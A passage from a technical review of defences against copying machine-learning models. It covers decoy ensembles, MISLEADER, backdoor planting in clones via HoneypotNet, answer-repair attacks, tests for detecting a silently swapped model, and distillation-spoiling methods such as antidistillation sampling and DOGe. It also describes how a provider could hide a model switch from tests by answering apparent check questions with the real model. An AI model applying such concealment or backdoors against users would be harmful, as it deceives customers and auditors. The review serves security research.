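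Jacobian-based augmentation was harder to stop. The digit classifier's clone fell from 88.5% to 79.0%, and the clothing classifier's clone fell only from 73.3% to 72.3%. This attack sends altered versions of real images, and the five models probably still agree on many of them.

Training the five models takes about five times as much computation as training one. Answering a query takes little extra computation because only one of the five models runs, and the routing network adds only about 2.5% in the CIFAR-10 test.

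*Isolation and Induction* (2023) points out that Adaptive Misinformation and the ensemble both exploit the copier's lack of suitable data. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) warns that a copier who adapts its queries can defeat both defenses. The ensemble also creates a new problem for the garage with dark, grainy photographs. Its models are trained to give different answers for unfamiliar images, so two pictures of the same van could get conflicting answers. The accuracy figures hardly reflect this harm because the test sets contain few such pictures.

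### MISLEADER: training a model to be hard to copy

Large models often train on varied public data that copiers can also get, so Cheng and colleagues don't assume that copiers send strange images. Their defence, MISLEADER, replaces the protected model with new models trained to match its outputs while being hard to copy.

The training has two levels. At the lower level, a simulated clone trains on the new model's answers to altered training images, which the program has cropped, flipped, distorted or recoloured to stand in for a copier's queries. At the upper level, the new model changes its parameters to reduce this total:

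total = disagreement with the protected model − λ × error of the simulated clone

The first term also includes errors on the true labels. The number λ sets how much the owner cares about stopping copiers.

Suppose one version of the new model has a disagreement of 0.10 and a simulated clone error of 0.20, while another has a disagreement of 0.12 and a clone error of 1.00. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 0.08 and 0.02, so training favours the second version. With λ at 0.001, they are about 0.100 and 0.119, so training favours the first. Cheng and colleagues chose λ from this range.

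They train three models this way, each with a different architecture, and return the average of their probabilities. They had found that a clone was most accurate when it shared the served model's architecture, and a mixture gives the copier no single architecture to match.

The main tests used generator attacks. These are the results for clones with a ResNet architecture, a common design for image networks.

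| Protected model's images | What the copier sees | Clone, no defence | Clone, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Labels only | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Probabilities | 58.7% | 15.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Labels only | 72.6% | 55.8% |

On handwritten digits, a copier who saw probabilities got a clone with 11.8% accuracy, down from 98.8%.

The label-only results are the more realistic measure of protection, because a copier who receives probabilities can keep only the top labels and run the label-only attack. On CIFAR-10, that would give a clone with about 71% accuracy instead of 40.7%. The defence can distort the probabilities considerably while leaving the top label unchanged, but changing many top labels would hurt genuine users.

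With the defence, accuracy for genuine users rose from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to the ensemble and its training, which is plausible because averaging several models usually improves accuracy. But the undefended service was a single model. An owner willing to run three models for every query could probably have achieved a similar improvement without the defence, so the defence may sacrifice some accuracy that this comparison doesn't show.

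The generator attacks also don't test the paper's main argument well, because their images are synthetic and often unlike ordinary photographs. For CIFAR-10, they needed 20 million queries when the model returned probabilities and 8 million when it returned only labels, so a rate limit might stop them. The KnockoffNets tests are more relevant because the copier had images similar to the training set. In these tests, Cheng and colleagues report improvements of more than 5% over older defences in many cases.

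### HoneypotNet: letting the copier have a flawed clone

*HoneypotNet* assumes that nobody can tell a copier's queries from a genuine user's. It plants a backdoor in the clone. The trigger is a small patch in the corner of an image, which makes the clone answer with a class that the original model's owner has chosen. For CIFAR-10 images, the patch is 6 by 6 pixels, about 3.5% of the image.

The owner trains the protected model's new final layer in 30 rounds, each with three steps:

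1. A small simulated clone trains on the layer's answers to photographs from the web.
2. The program adjusts the colours of the patch until the simulated clone gives the chosen class for patched photographs.
3. The layer trains to match the original model on ordinary photographs and to give the chosen class on patched ones.

The attacker never sees the patch. The idea is that a clone trained on the layer's answers to ordinary photographs learns the layer's weakness along with its skill.

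In the tests, attackers sent 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for KnockoffNets. Its last column gives the share of patched photographs that the clone assigned to the chosen class.

| Protected model's images | Clone, no defence | Clone, HoneypotNet | Patch works on the clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% |
| 200 kinds of bird | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% |
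| 256 kinds of object | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% |

Across five extraction attacks, the patch worked 57% to 92% of the time. The rate was highest when the attacker saw only labels, so the defence doesn't depend on the owner revealing probabilities. On clones of an undefended CIFAR-100 classifier, the patch worked at most 1.5% of the time.

The clones' ordinary accuracy changed little. It fell by at most 4.7 points and in one case rose by 1.3. *HoneypotNet* treats this as evidence that the service stays useful to genuine users. That inference is reasonable for CIFAR-10, but the evidence is indirect, and the four-point drop on the dataset with 256 kinds of object could partly reflect worse answers from the service. The original classifiers were between 71.6% and 91.6% accurate.

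The copier still gets a working classifier, but the owner can test a suspicious product by checking whether it gives the chosen class for more than, say, 10% of patched photographs. The paper also proposes using the patch to disable the product. That could hurt people who bought it without knowing where it came from, especially if they used it for something like medical screening.

The defence might also expose the owner's customers. In the third step, the layer that serves everyone learns to respond to the patch. The paper argues that confining the backdoor to this layer leaves the original model secure, but customers get their answers from the layer, so someone who discovered the patch could try to fool the service with it.

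### What the owner gains and loses without a detector

Serving everyone from the altered model protects the original from the first query onward, so a copier can't collect real answers before being flagged. Opening more accounts doesn't help the copier either. The owner also avoids storing each customer's query history, a practice that *HoneypotNet* describes as a privacy risk. Because nobody is switched between models, a single flag can't move a genuine customer to a worse one, and a copier sees no sudden change in the answers that would reveal they had been caught.

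The altered model has to be good enough for paying customers, so a clone still learns a lot from its answers. Detecting suspicious queries and altering only those answers protects the model much better when the copier's images are easy to detect. When a copier sent CIFAR-100 photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier defended by the diverse ensemble, the clone reached 68.5% accuracy. In a similar test, D-ADD, which detects such queries and answers them at random, held the clone to 12.4%. D-ADD would lose most of that advantage if the copier had real CIFAR-10 photographs, but the ensemble would also do little, because its models agree on those photographs.

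A defence that is part of the model is also harder to change. If customers complain, an owner with a detector can quickly loosen its threshold. With MISLEADER, the owner would have to choose a smaller λ and retrain three models, then repeat the training whenever the protected model was updated. HoneypotNet needs less work because only the final layer changes. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and training several versions of a large language model would cost far more.

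Genuine users with unusual data may be no better off without a detector. The garage with the old camera can still get worse answers from models trained to disagree or to resist copying, and no flag on its account shows the owner that anything went wrong. With a detector, support staff could at least find the false positive and restore the garage's access to the protected model.

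## Tests with copiers who know about the defence

Most copiers in the image experiments sent whatever pictures they had and trained on whatever answers they received. A copier who expects a detector and a substitute model can plan around them, which casts doubt on four assumptions behind switching: that copiers send unusual inputs, that nobody can repair an altered answer, that each copier uses one account, and that users can't tell when the model has changed.

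### Copiers who send ordinary inputs

Shafran and colleagues measured how much a copier learns by sending only inputs from the target model's training data, without their labels. They copied two undefended models, a CIFAR-10 classifier and a text model that classifies how one sentence relates to another.

| Share of the training data that the copier holds | Clone accuracy, photographs | Clone accuracy, sentences |
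|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| (Protected model) | 95.5% | 83.6% |

A detector of unusual inputs can't separate these queries from genuine ones. It might even flag them less often, because classifiers tend to be most confident on their training images.

In the same paper, Shafran and colleagues also tested copiers against their experimental switching system, which sends low-confidence queries to a substitute. To build the substitute, they sorted the training images of each class into five clusters and gave each cluster a false class. The substitute matches an unfamiliar image to the nearest cluster and returns realistic scores for that cluster's false class. Two similar pictures of house numbers can therefore get different labels if they fall in different clusters.

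Copiers in this test had some of the real training data and added other queries, such as pictures of house numbers. Without the switch, the extra queries improved a copier's clone by up to 50% if the copier had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4% if it had half. With the switch, the extra queries helped much less, and some copiers did worse than if they had sent only their real data. The clones matched the substitute's false labels more often than chance, so they had learned some of the false task. The switch did not remove what copiers had learned from suitable data.

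The effect was weaker for text. The protected model was often very confident about sentences from Wikipedia, and even about real words in a meaningless order, so the detector let many of them through. The CIFAR-10 image classifier was also overconfident at the ordinary temperature of 1, giving 59% of random-noise images a top probability above 0.90. At temperature 2, almost none of them passed that threshold, but the system wrongly flagged 15.9% of genuine photographs.

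The defenders reply that a copier with suitable data has already paid for much of what they want and gains only the labels. Like the cost estimates for CIFAR-10, this argument applies better to everyday photographs than to language models. It is also weak for medical images, which are expensive to label.

Recent defence papers have mostly accepted the criticism. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) calls it a strong assumption that a copier's queries differ from a genuine user's, and *MISLEADER* and *HoneypotNet* start from the same objection. All three abandon detection and alter the answers that every user receives.

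### Copiers who try to repair the answers

An altered answer may contain enough information for a copier to work out the original. Tang and colleagues tested this on several defences, including Adaptive Misinformation, which sends unfamiliar images to a model trained to give wrong answers. Their copiers knew how each defence worked and could reproduce its changes.

The strongest repair method uses a Bayes estimator. The copier considers many possible true outputs, works out what the defence would have returned for each one, and keeps those that match the answer it received. It then averages the matches to estimate the true output.

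There are too many possible outputs to try, so Tang and colleagues tried only those close to the true one. A real copier couldn't do this, because it doesn't know the true output. The next table therefore separates this attack from repairs that didn't use the true output. Each copier sent 50,000 photographs from a different dataset, and the figures are clone accuracies. "AM" stands for Adaptive Misinformation.

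| Protected model's images | No defence | AM, no repair | AM, best repair without help | AM, repair helped by true outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 83.0% | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| 200 kinds of bird | 71.3% | 52.1% | 49.1% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 87.1% |

The copier got past the switching defence almost completely when it had help from the true outputs. Without that help, the best repair added at most two points, and on birds it made the clone worse. A hard-switched answer contains almost nothing of the protected model's output, so the successful repairs may depend heavily on that help. The last column is best read as a worst case for the owner, not as evidence that copiers can undo a switch in practice.

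Two older defences that distort the real answer also failed against the helped repair. Clones of the object classifier reached 82.8% in both cases.

ModelGuard's own defence, ModelGuard-S, makes many different outputs look the same. It works from a lower limit on the copier's error. Let h be the copier's remaining uncertainty about each true probability after seeing the answers, measured as entropy. Then for any repair method,

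average squared error ≥ e^(2h) / (2πe)

Suppose the copier knows only that a probability lies between 0.5 and 0.9, with every value equally likely. Then h is the logarithm of the width, ln 0.4, and the limit is 0.16 / 17.1, or about 0.009. The copier's best guess is the midpoint, 0.7, which has an average squared error of 0.013. More computing power doesn't help, because the answer doesn't contain the missing information.

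To create this uncertainty, the owner keeps a list of stored answers for each top label. When a new output arrives, the handler sums the differences between the output's probabilities and those of each stored answer. It returns the first stored answer whose total difference is at most 1.0. If no stored answer is that close, it returns the new output and adds it to the end of the list.

Suppose the first photograph of a car gets 0.90 for car, 0.09 for truck and 0.01 for carrot, and the handler stores that answer. A second photograph gets 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The total difference is 0.30 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.60, which is within the limit of 1.0, so the user receives the first answer instead. A third gets 0.38, 0.26 and 0.36, which differs from the first by 1.04 and is stored as a new answer. A fourth gets 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. This is much closer to the third answer, but the user receives the first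 because it is still within 1.0.

Returning the first match instead of the closest keeps answers consistent. Under a closest-match rule, the fourth photograph would have received one answer before the third arrived and another afterwards. Tang and colleagues tested that rule by sending 50,000 images twice. Between 393 and 2,443 answers changed, depending on the classifier, and averaging the two versions of each gave a result closer to the true output. This supports the earlier advice that a switching system should store its answers.

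Against the most successful attack on each classifier, ModelGuard-S limited clones to 75.2% on objects, 55.6% on birds, 59.7% on CIFAR-100 and 85.4% on CIFAR-10. Returning only the top label did about as well, limiting clones to between 53.3% and 86.2%, but ModelGuard-S has the advantage of still giving customers some information about confidence.

That information can be badly wrong, though. In the example above, the second photograph's confidence rose from 60% to 90%, so the insurer whose staff check every label below 80% would no longer check it. ModelGuard-S never changes the top label, so the service's measured accuracy stays the same despite this harm. Adaptive Misinformation lowered that accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points in the same tests.

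ModelGuard-S treats all users alike, so it isn't a switching defence. An owner could use it for unflagged accounts and a substitute for flagged ones, but the experiments don't cover that combination.

### Copiers with many accounts

Some defences track how much each user has learned and respond when the total gets too high. Tang and colleagues object that copiers can divide their queries among several users and pool the answers, but they don't measure the effect.

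The closest measurement comes from the earlier experiment with WildChat traffic, which tested detection without switching anyone. Its best detector missed at least 69% of the accounts in the campaigns it caught. Even if the owner switched the flagged accounts before their first query, a copier seeking 10,000 answers would get 6,900 to 8,800 real ones.

Those real answers would be mixed with answers from the substitute. The experiment didn't test a clone trained on such a mixture, so the share of accounts flagged is only a rough guide to how well the defence protects the model.

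As described earlier, defenders can respond by judging each query separately or by linking accounts. Judging queries separately fails against ordinary inputs, and linking accounts risks switching many genuine users to the substitute model at once.

Many accounts also make consistency harder. If the handler switches one account but not another, the same question gets answers from two different models. ModelGuard-S could have a milder version of this problem if the owner kept a separate list of stored answers for each account instead of one shared list, because the separate lists would fill in different orders.

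### Users who test whether the model has changed

US agencies report that copiers check the quality of the answers they collect. Customers also have reason to check, because a company that resells access to someone else's model can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. Most research on detecting a changed model concerns this kind of cheating, but the same tests work for a copier checking for a decoy.

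*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The user puts the same questions to a source they trust and to the interface they want to check, then compares the two sets of answers. If the model's weights are public, the trusted source can be a copy on the user's own computer. Otherwise, it can be the same interface at an earlier date.

The test then checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which Liu and colleagues' detector applied to users' questions. This is the similarity within one set plus the similarity within the other, minus twice the similarity between them.

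The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. "The red van stopped" and "the red car stopped" match in three of four positions if each word is one token. Suppose last month's answers match one another in 30% of positions, this week's match one another in 34%, and last month's match this week's in 20%. The result is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.24.

To judge whether 0.24 is large, the user can shuffle all the answers into two random piles and recalculate the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If only 20 of the shuffles give 0.24 or more, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. A user who accepts a 5% false alarm rate would conclude that the model has changed.

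The test's power is its chance of detecting a real change. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With these 250 answers from each source, the median power was 77.4% against versions of the same model that had been compressed or watermarked. Replacing the model entirely was easier to detect. Among 13 models, power was 100% for every pair except some within Meta's Llama family. Power was 75% for a large and a small Llama 3.1 model, and 76% for small models from two successive Llama generations.

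These exceptions matter for switching because an older or smaller relative is the obvious substitute. Even so, a user who ran this test would notice such a switch about three times in four. The test could also detect a substitute made by retraining the original. More than half the time, it detected a Llama model that had been retrained on code, although the test questions were unrelated to code.

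Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Some of the differences were as large as those between models from different developers. But the test can't show why answers differ, and compression or changed settings could produce the same result as a deliberate swap. None of these companies was known to be running a decoy, so the evidence is about ordinary services and not a switching defence.

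### Mixing real and substitute answers

An owner can make the substitution harder to detect by switching only some queries. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* with a compressed version of a Llama model. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the answers, the two-sample test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no more often than it raised false alarms. But a compressed version is much closer to the original model than a decoy that gave false answers would be.

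Later tests look for individual odd answers in a mixture. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, score each answer by how surprising its tokens are to a local copy of the advertised model:

score = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the local model assigns to it. An answer's score is the number of standard deviations by which its total surprise exceeds the expected total. For example, if the total is 55, the expected total is 35 and the standard deviation is 5, the score is 4. The method counts answers with scores above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. In one setting, the limit was five answers out of 200.

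Honest services also differ from the local copy because they use different temperatures and other settings, so the method first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It sets its limit using many legitimate configurations, so an honest service rarely exceeds it.

The next table gives the test's power with 200 requests when the advertised model was Qwen3.8-27B and answers were up to 400 tokens long.

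| Substitute | 10% of answers replaced | 25% of answers replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Older release, from an outside provider | 69% | 98% |
| Older release, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 7% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Model from another developer | 100% | 100% |

The two older-release rows show how much the result can depend on how a service runs the same model. An owner who used an older release as the default model might or might not escape this test entirely. The default model also does the least harm to a wrongly flagged user, so in this case the same choice can reduce harm and improve concealment. A decoy with a different style or different knowledge would probably be much easier to notice.

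The false alarm rate was 6.9% or less on each of 26 ordinary services. But an honest service that added its own hidden instructions to every conversation set off the alarm in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A copier who got an alarm therefore couldn't be sure it had found a decoy.

Other tests gave very different results for the same methods. *API-TAIL* set the limits for versions of the two-sample test and a rank test to allow for the same range of honest settings, and on short answers neither had any power against 10% replacement. The rank test, as *DiFR* (2025) describes it, compares one answer from the interface with typically 100 from a local model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that ranks a substituted model above a genuine one about 99% of the time from a single query, and can also estimate what fraction of requests goes elsewhere.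 It uses random probes, which a query handler might learn to recognise.

Developers of closed models have some protection from the more sensitive tests, because *API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights, which outsiders don't have. Users of these models can still compare new answers with old ones, but only if they saved a suitable set before the switch. Copiers routinely store answers, but few genuine customers would ask the same question ten times and keep the results.

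### How owners can hide a switch, and who pays for it

Mixing the substitute's answers with the real model's is the simplest way to hide a switch, but it weakens the defence. If the substitute answers only 20% of the queries, the copier still gets real answers to the other 80%. An owner who wants to spoil a clone needs the substitute to answer a much larger share, which makes the switch easier to detect.

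Cai and colleagues describe another tactic, in which a dishonest provider recognises likely test questions and answers them with the real model. A switching defence could do the same, using the real model for anything that looked like a check and the substitute for the user's ordinary questions. This could deceive a copier who relied on well-known benchmarks, but not one whose checks looked like their other questions.

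Hiding the switch from tests would be especially bad for a genuine user flagged by mistake. Ordinary silent switching at least leaves customers a chance to discover the drop in quality, but hiding it from tests removes that chance for honest customers as well as copiers. A hospital might test the service on standard medical questions, get excellent results, and then receive the substitute's answers when it asks about its patients.

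Owners can also reveal less information, for example by withholding token probabilities. Cai and colleagues found that comparing these probabilities gives a stronger signal of a model switch than comparing text, although small differences between computers and software still cause noise. As of March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none. Withholding them also makes the service less useful to customers who rely on the model's confidence.

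For customers who need certainty, Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can prove which software and model are running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced tokens per second by less than 3%. An owner who offered such proof to every account could no longer switch users to a substitute model without disclosing it.

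## What a student model learns from weaker or altered answers

The switching experiments described so far protected classifiers, whose substitutes only have to return a wrong label from a short list. In Adaptive Misinformation, for example, the substitute labels a car as a carrot. A language model's substitute has to write whole explanations, proofs and programs, many of which copiers can check.

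A copier who asks for a program that sorts invoices by date can run it on a few invoices and discard it if it fails. If a decoy gave wrong answers to 40% of 10,000 such requests, the copier would still have 6,000 good examples after checking. Someone copying an image classifier usually can't check answers this way, because they send the images to learn the labels. A genuine user may check less carefully than the copier and could run a subtly faulty program for months. Wrong answers should be harder to filter out in subjects that a computer can't check, such as legal advice, but they could also seriously harm genuine users in those subjects.

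The training method also works poorly for language models. The reversed loss described earlier teaches a decoy to avoid the correct label. A language model writes one token at a time, so the same loss would teach it to avoid the correct next token, including ordinary words such as "the". It would produce gibberish that any user would notice. Defences for language models therefore mostly try to keep the final answer right while hiding the reasoning or making it less useful for training.

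### Right answers with the reasoning hidden

In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study of how much a student gains from seeing a teacher's exact reasoning. The company was concerned about cyber skills, because a student trained on harmless coding and defensive tasks may learn skills that also help in an attack, such as how to find software flaws.

Both students started as the same pretrained model. The baseline student learned from the teacher's final responses, reasoning summaries and interactions with tools, which are what a user normally sees. The other student had access to the exact reasoning traces. The teacher's tasks were in programming and defensive cybersecurity, according to Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

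Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the students learned to reproduce stored text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems itself, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better. After reinforcement learning, Okdiario reports, it stayed ahead at the largest amount of computing tested, but the baseline student did better at smaller amounts. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* calls these amounts inference budgets, meaning the computing a model can use for its answers. It mentions the advantage at higher budgets but not the reversal at lower ones. Neither account gives the size of the differences.

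OpenAI takes the results as a sign that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That seems reasonable for copiers who can run long computations, who may be the most dangerous. But the study gives little support for a substitute that only hides its reasoning, because OpenAI already hides the traces from every customer and the baseline student had the same material as an ordinary user. To protect more than the normal service does, a substitute would also have to leave out the summaries or the tool interactions.

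Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026), in *CoT-Proxy*, gave students even less to learn from. The students trained on a teacher's actions in long tasks, with the reasoning left blank and a penalty that kept each student close to its original behaviour. When later allowed to reason before acting, they reasoned in their own style but acted like the teacher. In a second version, the students also saw short summaries of the teacher's reasoning. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps.

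| What the student learned from | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 7% |
| Actions of Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model | 18% |
| The same teacher's actions and short summaries | 35% |
| Visible outputs and summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model | 48% |

With the open teacher, the actions alone added 11 points and the summaries added another 17. So a substitute that left out the summaries might remove more than half of a copier's gain, though the copier would still benefit from the actions. A wrongly flagged user would still get the task done, but without an explanation of how the model did it, which is a much smaller loss than a false answer.

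Shortening the reasoning may protect the teacher much less than removing it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had a small model write approximate reasoning from a teacher's summaries and answers, then trained students on it. With an open teacher, these students at first did worse than students trained on the full traces, but reinforcement learning almost closed the gap on harder maths problems. The final result was similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and learned only maths. This may explain why OpenAI still found an advantage for exact traces at its largest budget.

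### Antidistillation sampling

An owner who shows the reasoning can instead change its wording. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, choose each token partly for the damage it should do to a student. The owner doesn't know what the clone will look like, so a small "proxy" model takes its place. The method has three steps:

1. The owner measures the proxy's loss on a task such as school maths, and calculates which small change to its parameters would raise that loss fastest.
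2. The owner makes a copy of the proxy with that change, which is slightly worse at the task.
3. As the teacher writes, the program compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token, and favours tokens that the worse copy finds more likely.

Training on a favoured token should push a student in the same direction as the worse copy. At the ordinary temperature of 1, the formulas are:

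token's weight = teacher's probability × e^(λ × Δ)

Δ = (log-probability in the worse copy − log-probability in the proxy) / ε

ε is the size of the change to the proxy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The program rescales the weights to sum to one. Suppose ε is 0.0001 and λ is 0.0025, close to values in the paper, and the teacher can continue a calculation in three ways.

| Next token | Teacher's probability | Difference in log-probability | Multiplier | New probability |
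|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | −0.02 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| then | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| hmm | 0.10 | +0.04 | 2.72 | 0.28 |

All three tokens were plausible to begin with, but the chance of "hmm" has risen from one in ten to more than one in four. The teacher samples this way at every token and continues from what it has already written, so strong settings damage its own reasoning too.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from DeepSeek and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The proxy was a Qwen model, so the defence doesn't require the owner to guess the clone's design. They compared the method with raising the temperature, which makes the teacher's choices more random. Raising the temperature had to reduce the teacher's accuracy to 20% to make the student worse than it was before it saw any of the teacher's answers,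 while antidistillation sampling did this with the teacher still at 70%.

The paper's sample traces show roughly what a wrongly flagged user would see. With the teacher at 82% accuracy, the reasoning about a savings problem read almost normally, although the answer called the saver "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, one trace began with unrelated words and a claim that the model's main role was to provide requests in a computer protocol, but the model then correctly solved a problem about a painter's sales. At 28%, much of the reasoning was fragments of English and Chinese, but the final answer was still right.

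All three would count as successes if judged by accuracy alone. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* therefore argues that tests of a defence should also measure whether the reasoning is fluent and usable. A customer who saw the painter trace would probably stop trusting the service, and a copier would know that something had changed.

### What survives further training

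Javaheri and colleagues independently tested antidistillation sampling. They object that researchers in earlier evaluations measured the student straight after it had imitated the teacher, whereas a serious developer would then train it further with reinforcement learning. They used a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters and a student with 0.5 billion, and set the defence to three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value.

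The defence lowered the student's accuracy after imitation. But after reinforcement learning, the students from the 10% and 30% settings did almost as well as a student trained on unaltered answers. They also did better than a student trained by reinforcement learning without any of the teacher's answers, so the copier still benefited from the altered answers.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an approach that the student sometimes tries. A student that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts has about a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64, and training can then make success more common. Javaheri and colleagues found that imitation raised the number of problems a student could solve given many attempts, even when it raised ordinary accuracy less than reinforcement learning did. A defence that leaves the student unreliable but shows it useful methods may therefore achieve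 very little.

At the 86% setting, the damage did last. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to the student having "a very bad teacher", a description that also fits a decoy. They consider even a 10% loss too much for a public service. An owner who switched only flagged users could tolerate a larger loss, but at 86%, a genuine user flagged by mistake would get about one right answer for every seven the normal teacher gave.

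### DOGe and later ways of altering the reasoning

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the alteration into the model, so it needs no extra calculation as the model writes. They retrain only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The training aims to reduce this total:

total = error on the task − λ × average divergence from the proxy students

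The divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those of several fixed proxy students. (The printed formula adds this term, which would make the model easier to imitate, but the text makes clear that training should increase the divergence.) The divergence applies only to reasoning tokens. Final-answer tokens count only towards the first term, so the model should learn to reach right answers by steps that a small model would be unlikely to produce.

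A step that a small model wouldn't expect can mislead a student, but it might also be the clever step that makes a strong teacher worth copying. Li and colleagues' theorem that DOGe harms students assumes that whatever is hard for the proxies to learn from is also hard for other students, so the case for DOGe depends on experiments. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 1-billion-parameter Llama student, they report that the teacher kept or improved its accuracy and the student's fell sharply on several benchmarks. DOGe's inventors ran these experiments themselves and measured the student before any reinforcement learning.

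DOGe is especially relevant to switching because a provider can swap only the model's final layer. In a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and an internal state of 4,000 numbers, that layer has about 600 million parameters, far fewer than a second large model would have. The provider could use the ordinary layer for most accounts and the defensive one for flagged accounts. Li and colleagues mention swapping as a convenience, not as part of a system with a detector. Both DOGe and antidistillation sampling would do less for a provider that hides its model's reasoning, since the copier would see only a summary of the altered tokens, which might leave out the confusing parts.

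Rewriting the whole trace can affect the student more. Ma and colleagues reduced a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to about 10%, close to random guessing. Another of their methods changed only 30 tokens in each trace and had little effect. They suspect that 30 was too few, because a more successful method changed over 100 on average in school maths problems.

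Changing more of the text also makes the defence easier to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* factors in the risk of detection and alters only a few parts of the trace that strongly influence the answer. That could help a silent switch go unnoticed, but a copier who uses reinforcement learning might still recover what the alterations were meant to spoil.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A default model that doesn't alter its answers protects the owner only if a weaker model's answers are much less useful for training a copy. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) gives evidence against this. It compared training data that a small model and a large one generated with the same amount of computation, which let the small model make several attempts at each problem for every one by the large model. The small model's data covered more of the problems and contained more varied solutions, and students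 trained on it consistently did better than those trained on the large model's data.

Suppose the large model solves 60% of problems and the small one solves 35%, but three attempts by the small model cost the same as one by the large model. If the attempts are independent, at least one of the three is correct about 73% of the time. A copier who can check the answers would therefore get correct solutions to more problems from the small model.

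But a silent switch removes the price advantage, because the copier still pays the protected model's price and gets one weak answer per query instead of three. The 2024 result therefore shows only that answers from a weaker model can be good training material, not that a switched copier would do better than before.

More recent results also suggest that a modest drop in the teacher's quality may not matter much. In the AppWorld tests, an open teacher model with 27 billion parameters raised the small student's score from 7% to 35%. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiment, a student trained on a teacher that had lost 30% of its accuracy was, after reinforcement learning, about as good as one trained on the undamaged teacher. An older default model might be a worse teacher than the damaged one, however, because it may never have learned the skills that the damaged teacher retained despite its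 lower accuracy.

Developers also use older models as teachers. Infobae's *China usa modelos de IA de Estados Unidos para entrenar sistemas propios* (2026) summarises a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food delivery company Meituan used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released almost two years earlier, to generate plans for coordinating AI agents. An earlier project used the cheaper GPT-4o mini to translate about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1, helping to produce 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model.

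These documents show demand for weaker models' answers, but not how much the resulting students improved. An answer can also stay useful for a long time. According to Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude*, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team can keep a solution to a hard problem and reuse it for training without paying the teacher's provider again.

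### Improvement without the protected model's best skills

A copier can gain a lot from a default model and still miss the abilities it wanted. In the AppWorld results, the student gained 28 points from the open teacher and 41 from GPT-5.6 Luna. If the open teacher had been a provider's default model and Luna its protected model, switching the copier to the default from the start would have prevented about a third of the gain. This estimate is rough because the teachers differed in their summaries as well as their abilities.

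An average score can also hide which abilities the student gained. Suppose the student starts out able to do 30 of 100 tasks, the default model can do 60, and the protected model can do the same 60 and 20 more. Training on the default model's answers might raise the student to 50. That is a poor result for an owner trying to stop a competitor from catching up. But the training data contain no correct example of the 20 tasks that only the protected model can do, so the switch may have worked for an owner worried mainly about those.

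Reinforcement learning makes this protection less certain. A clone that has learned the basics from the default model might occasionally solve some of the 20 tasks, and further training could then make it reliable at them. This probably depends on how far those tasks are from anything the default model can do. Testing this would require scoring the 20 tasks separately, before and after reinforcement learning, and none of these studies does that for a default model and the protected model it replaces.

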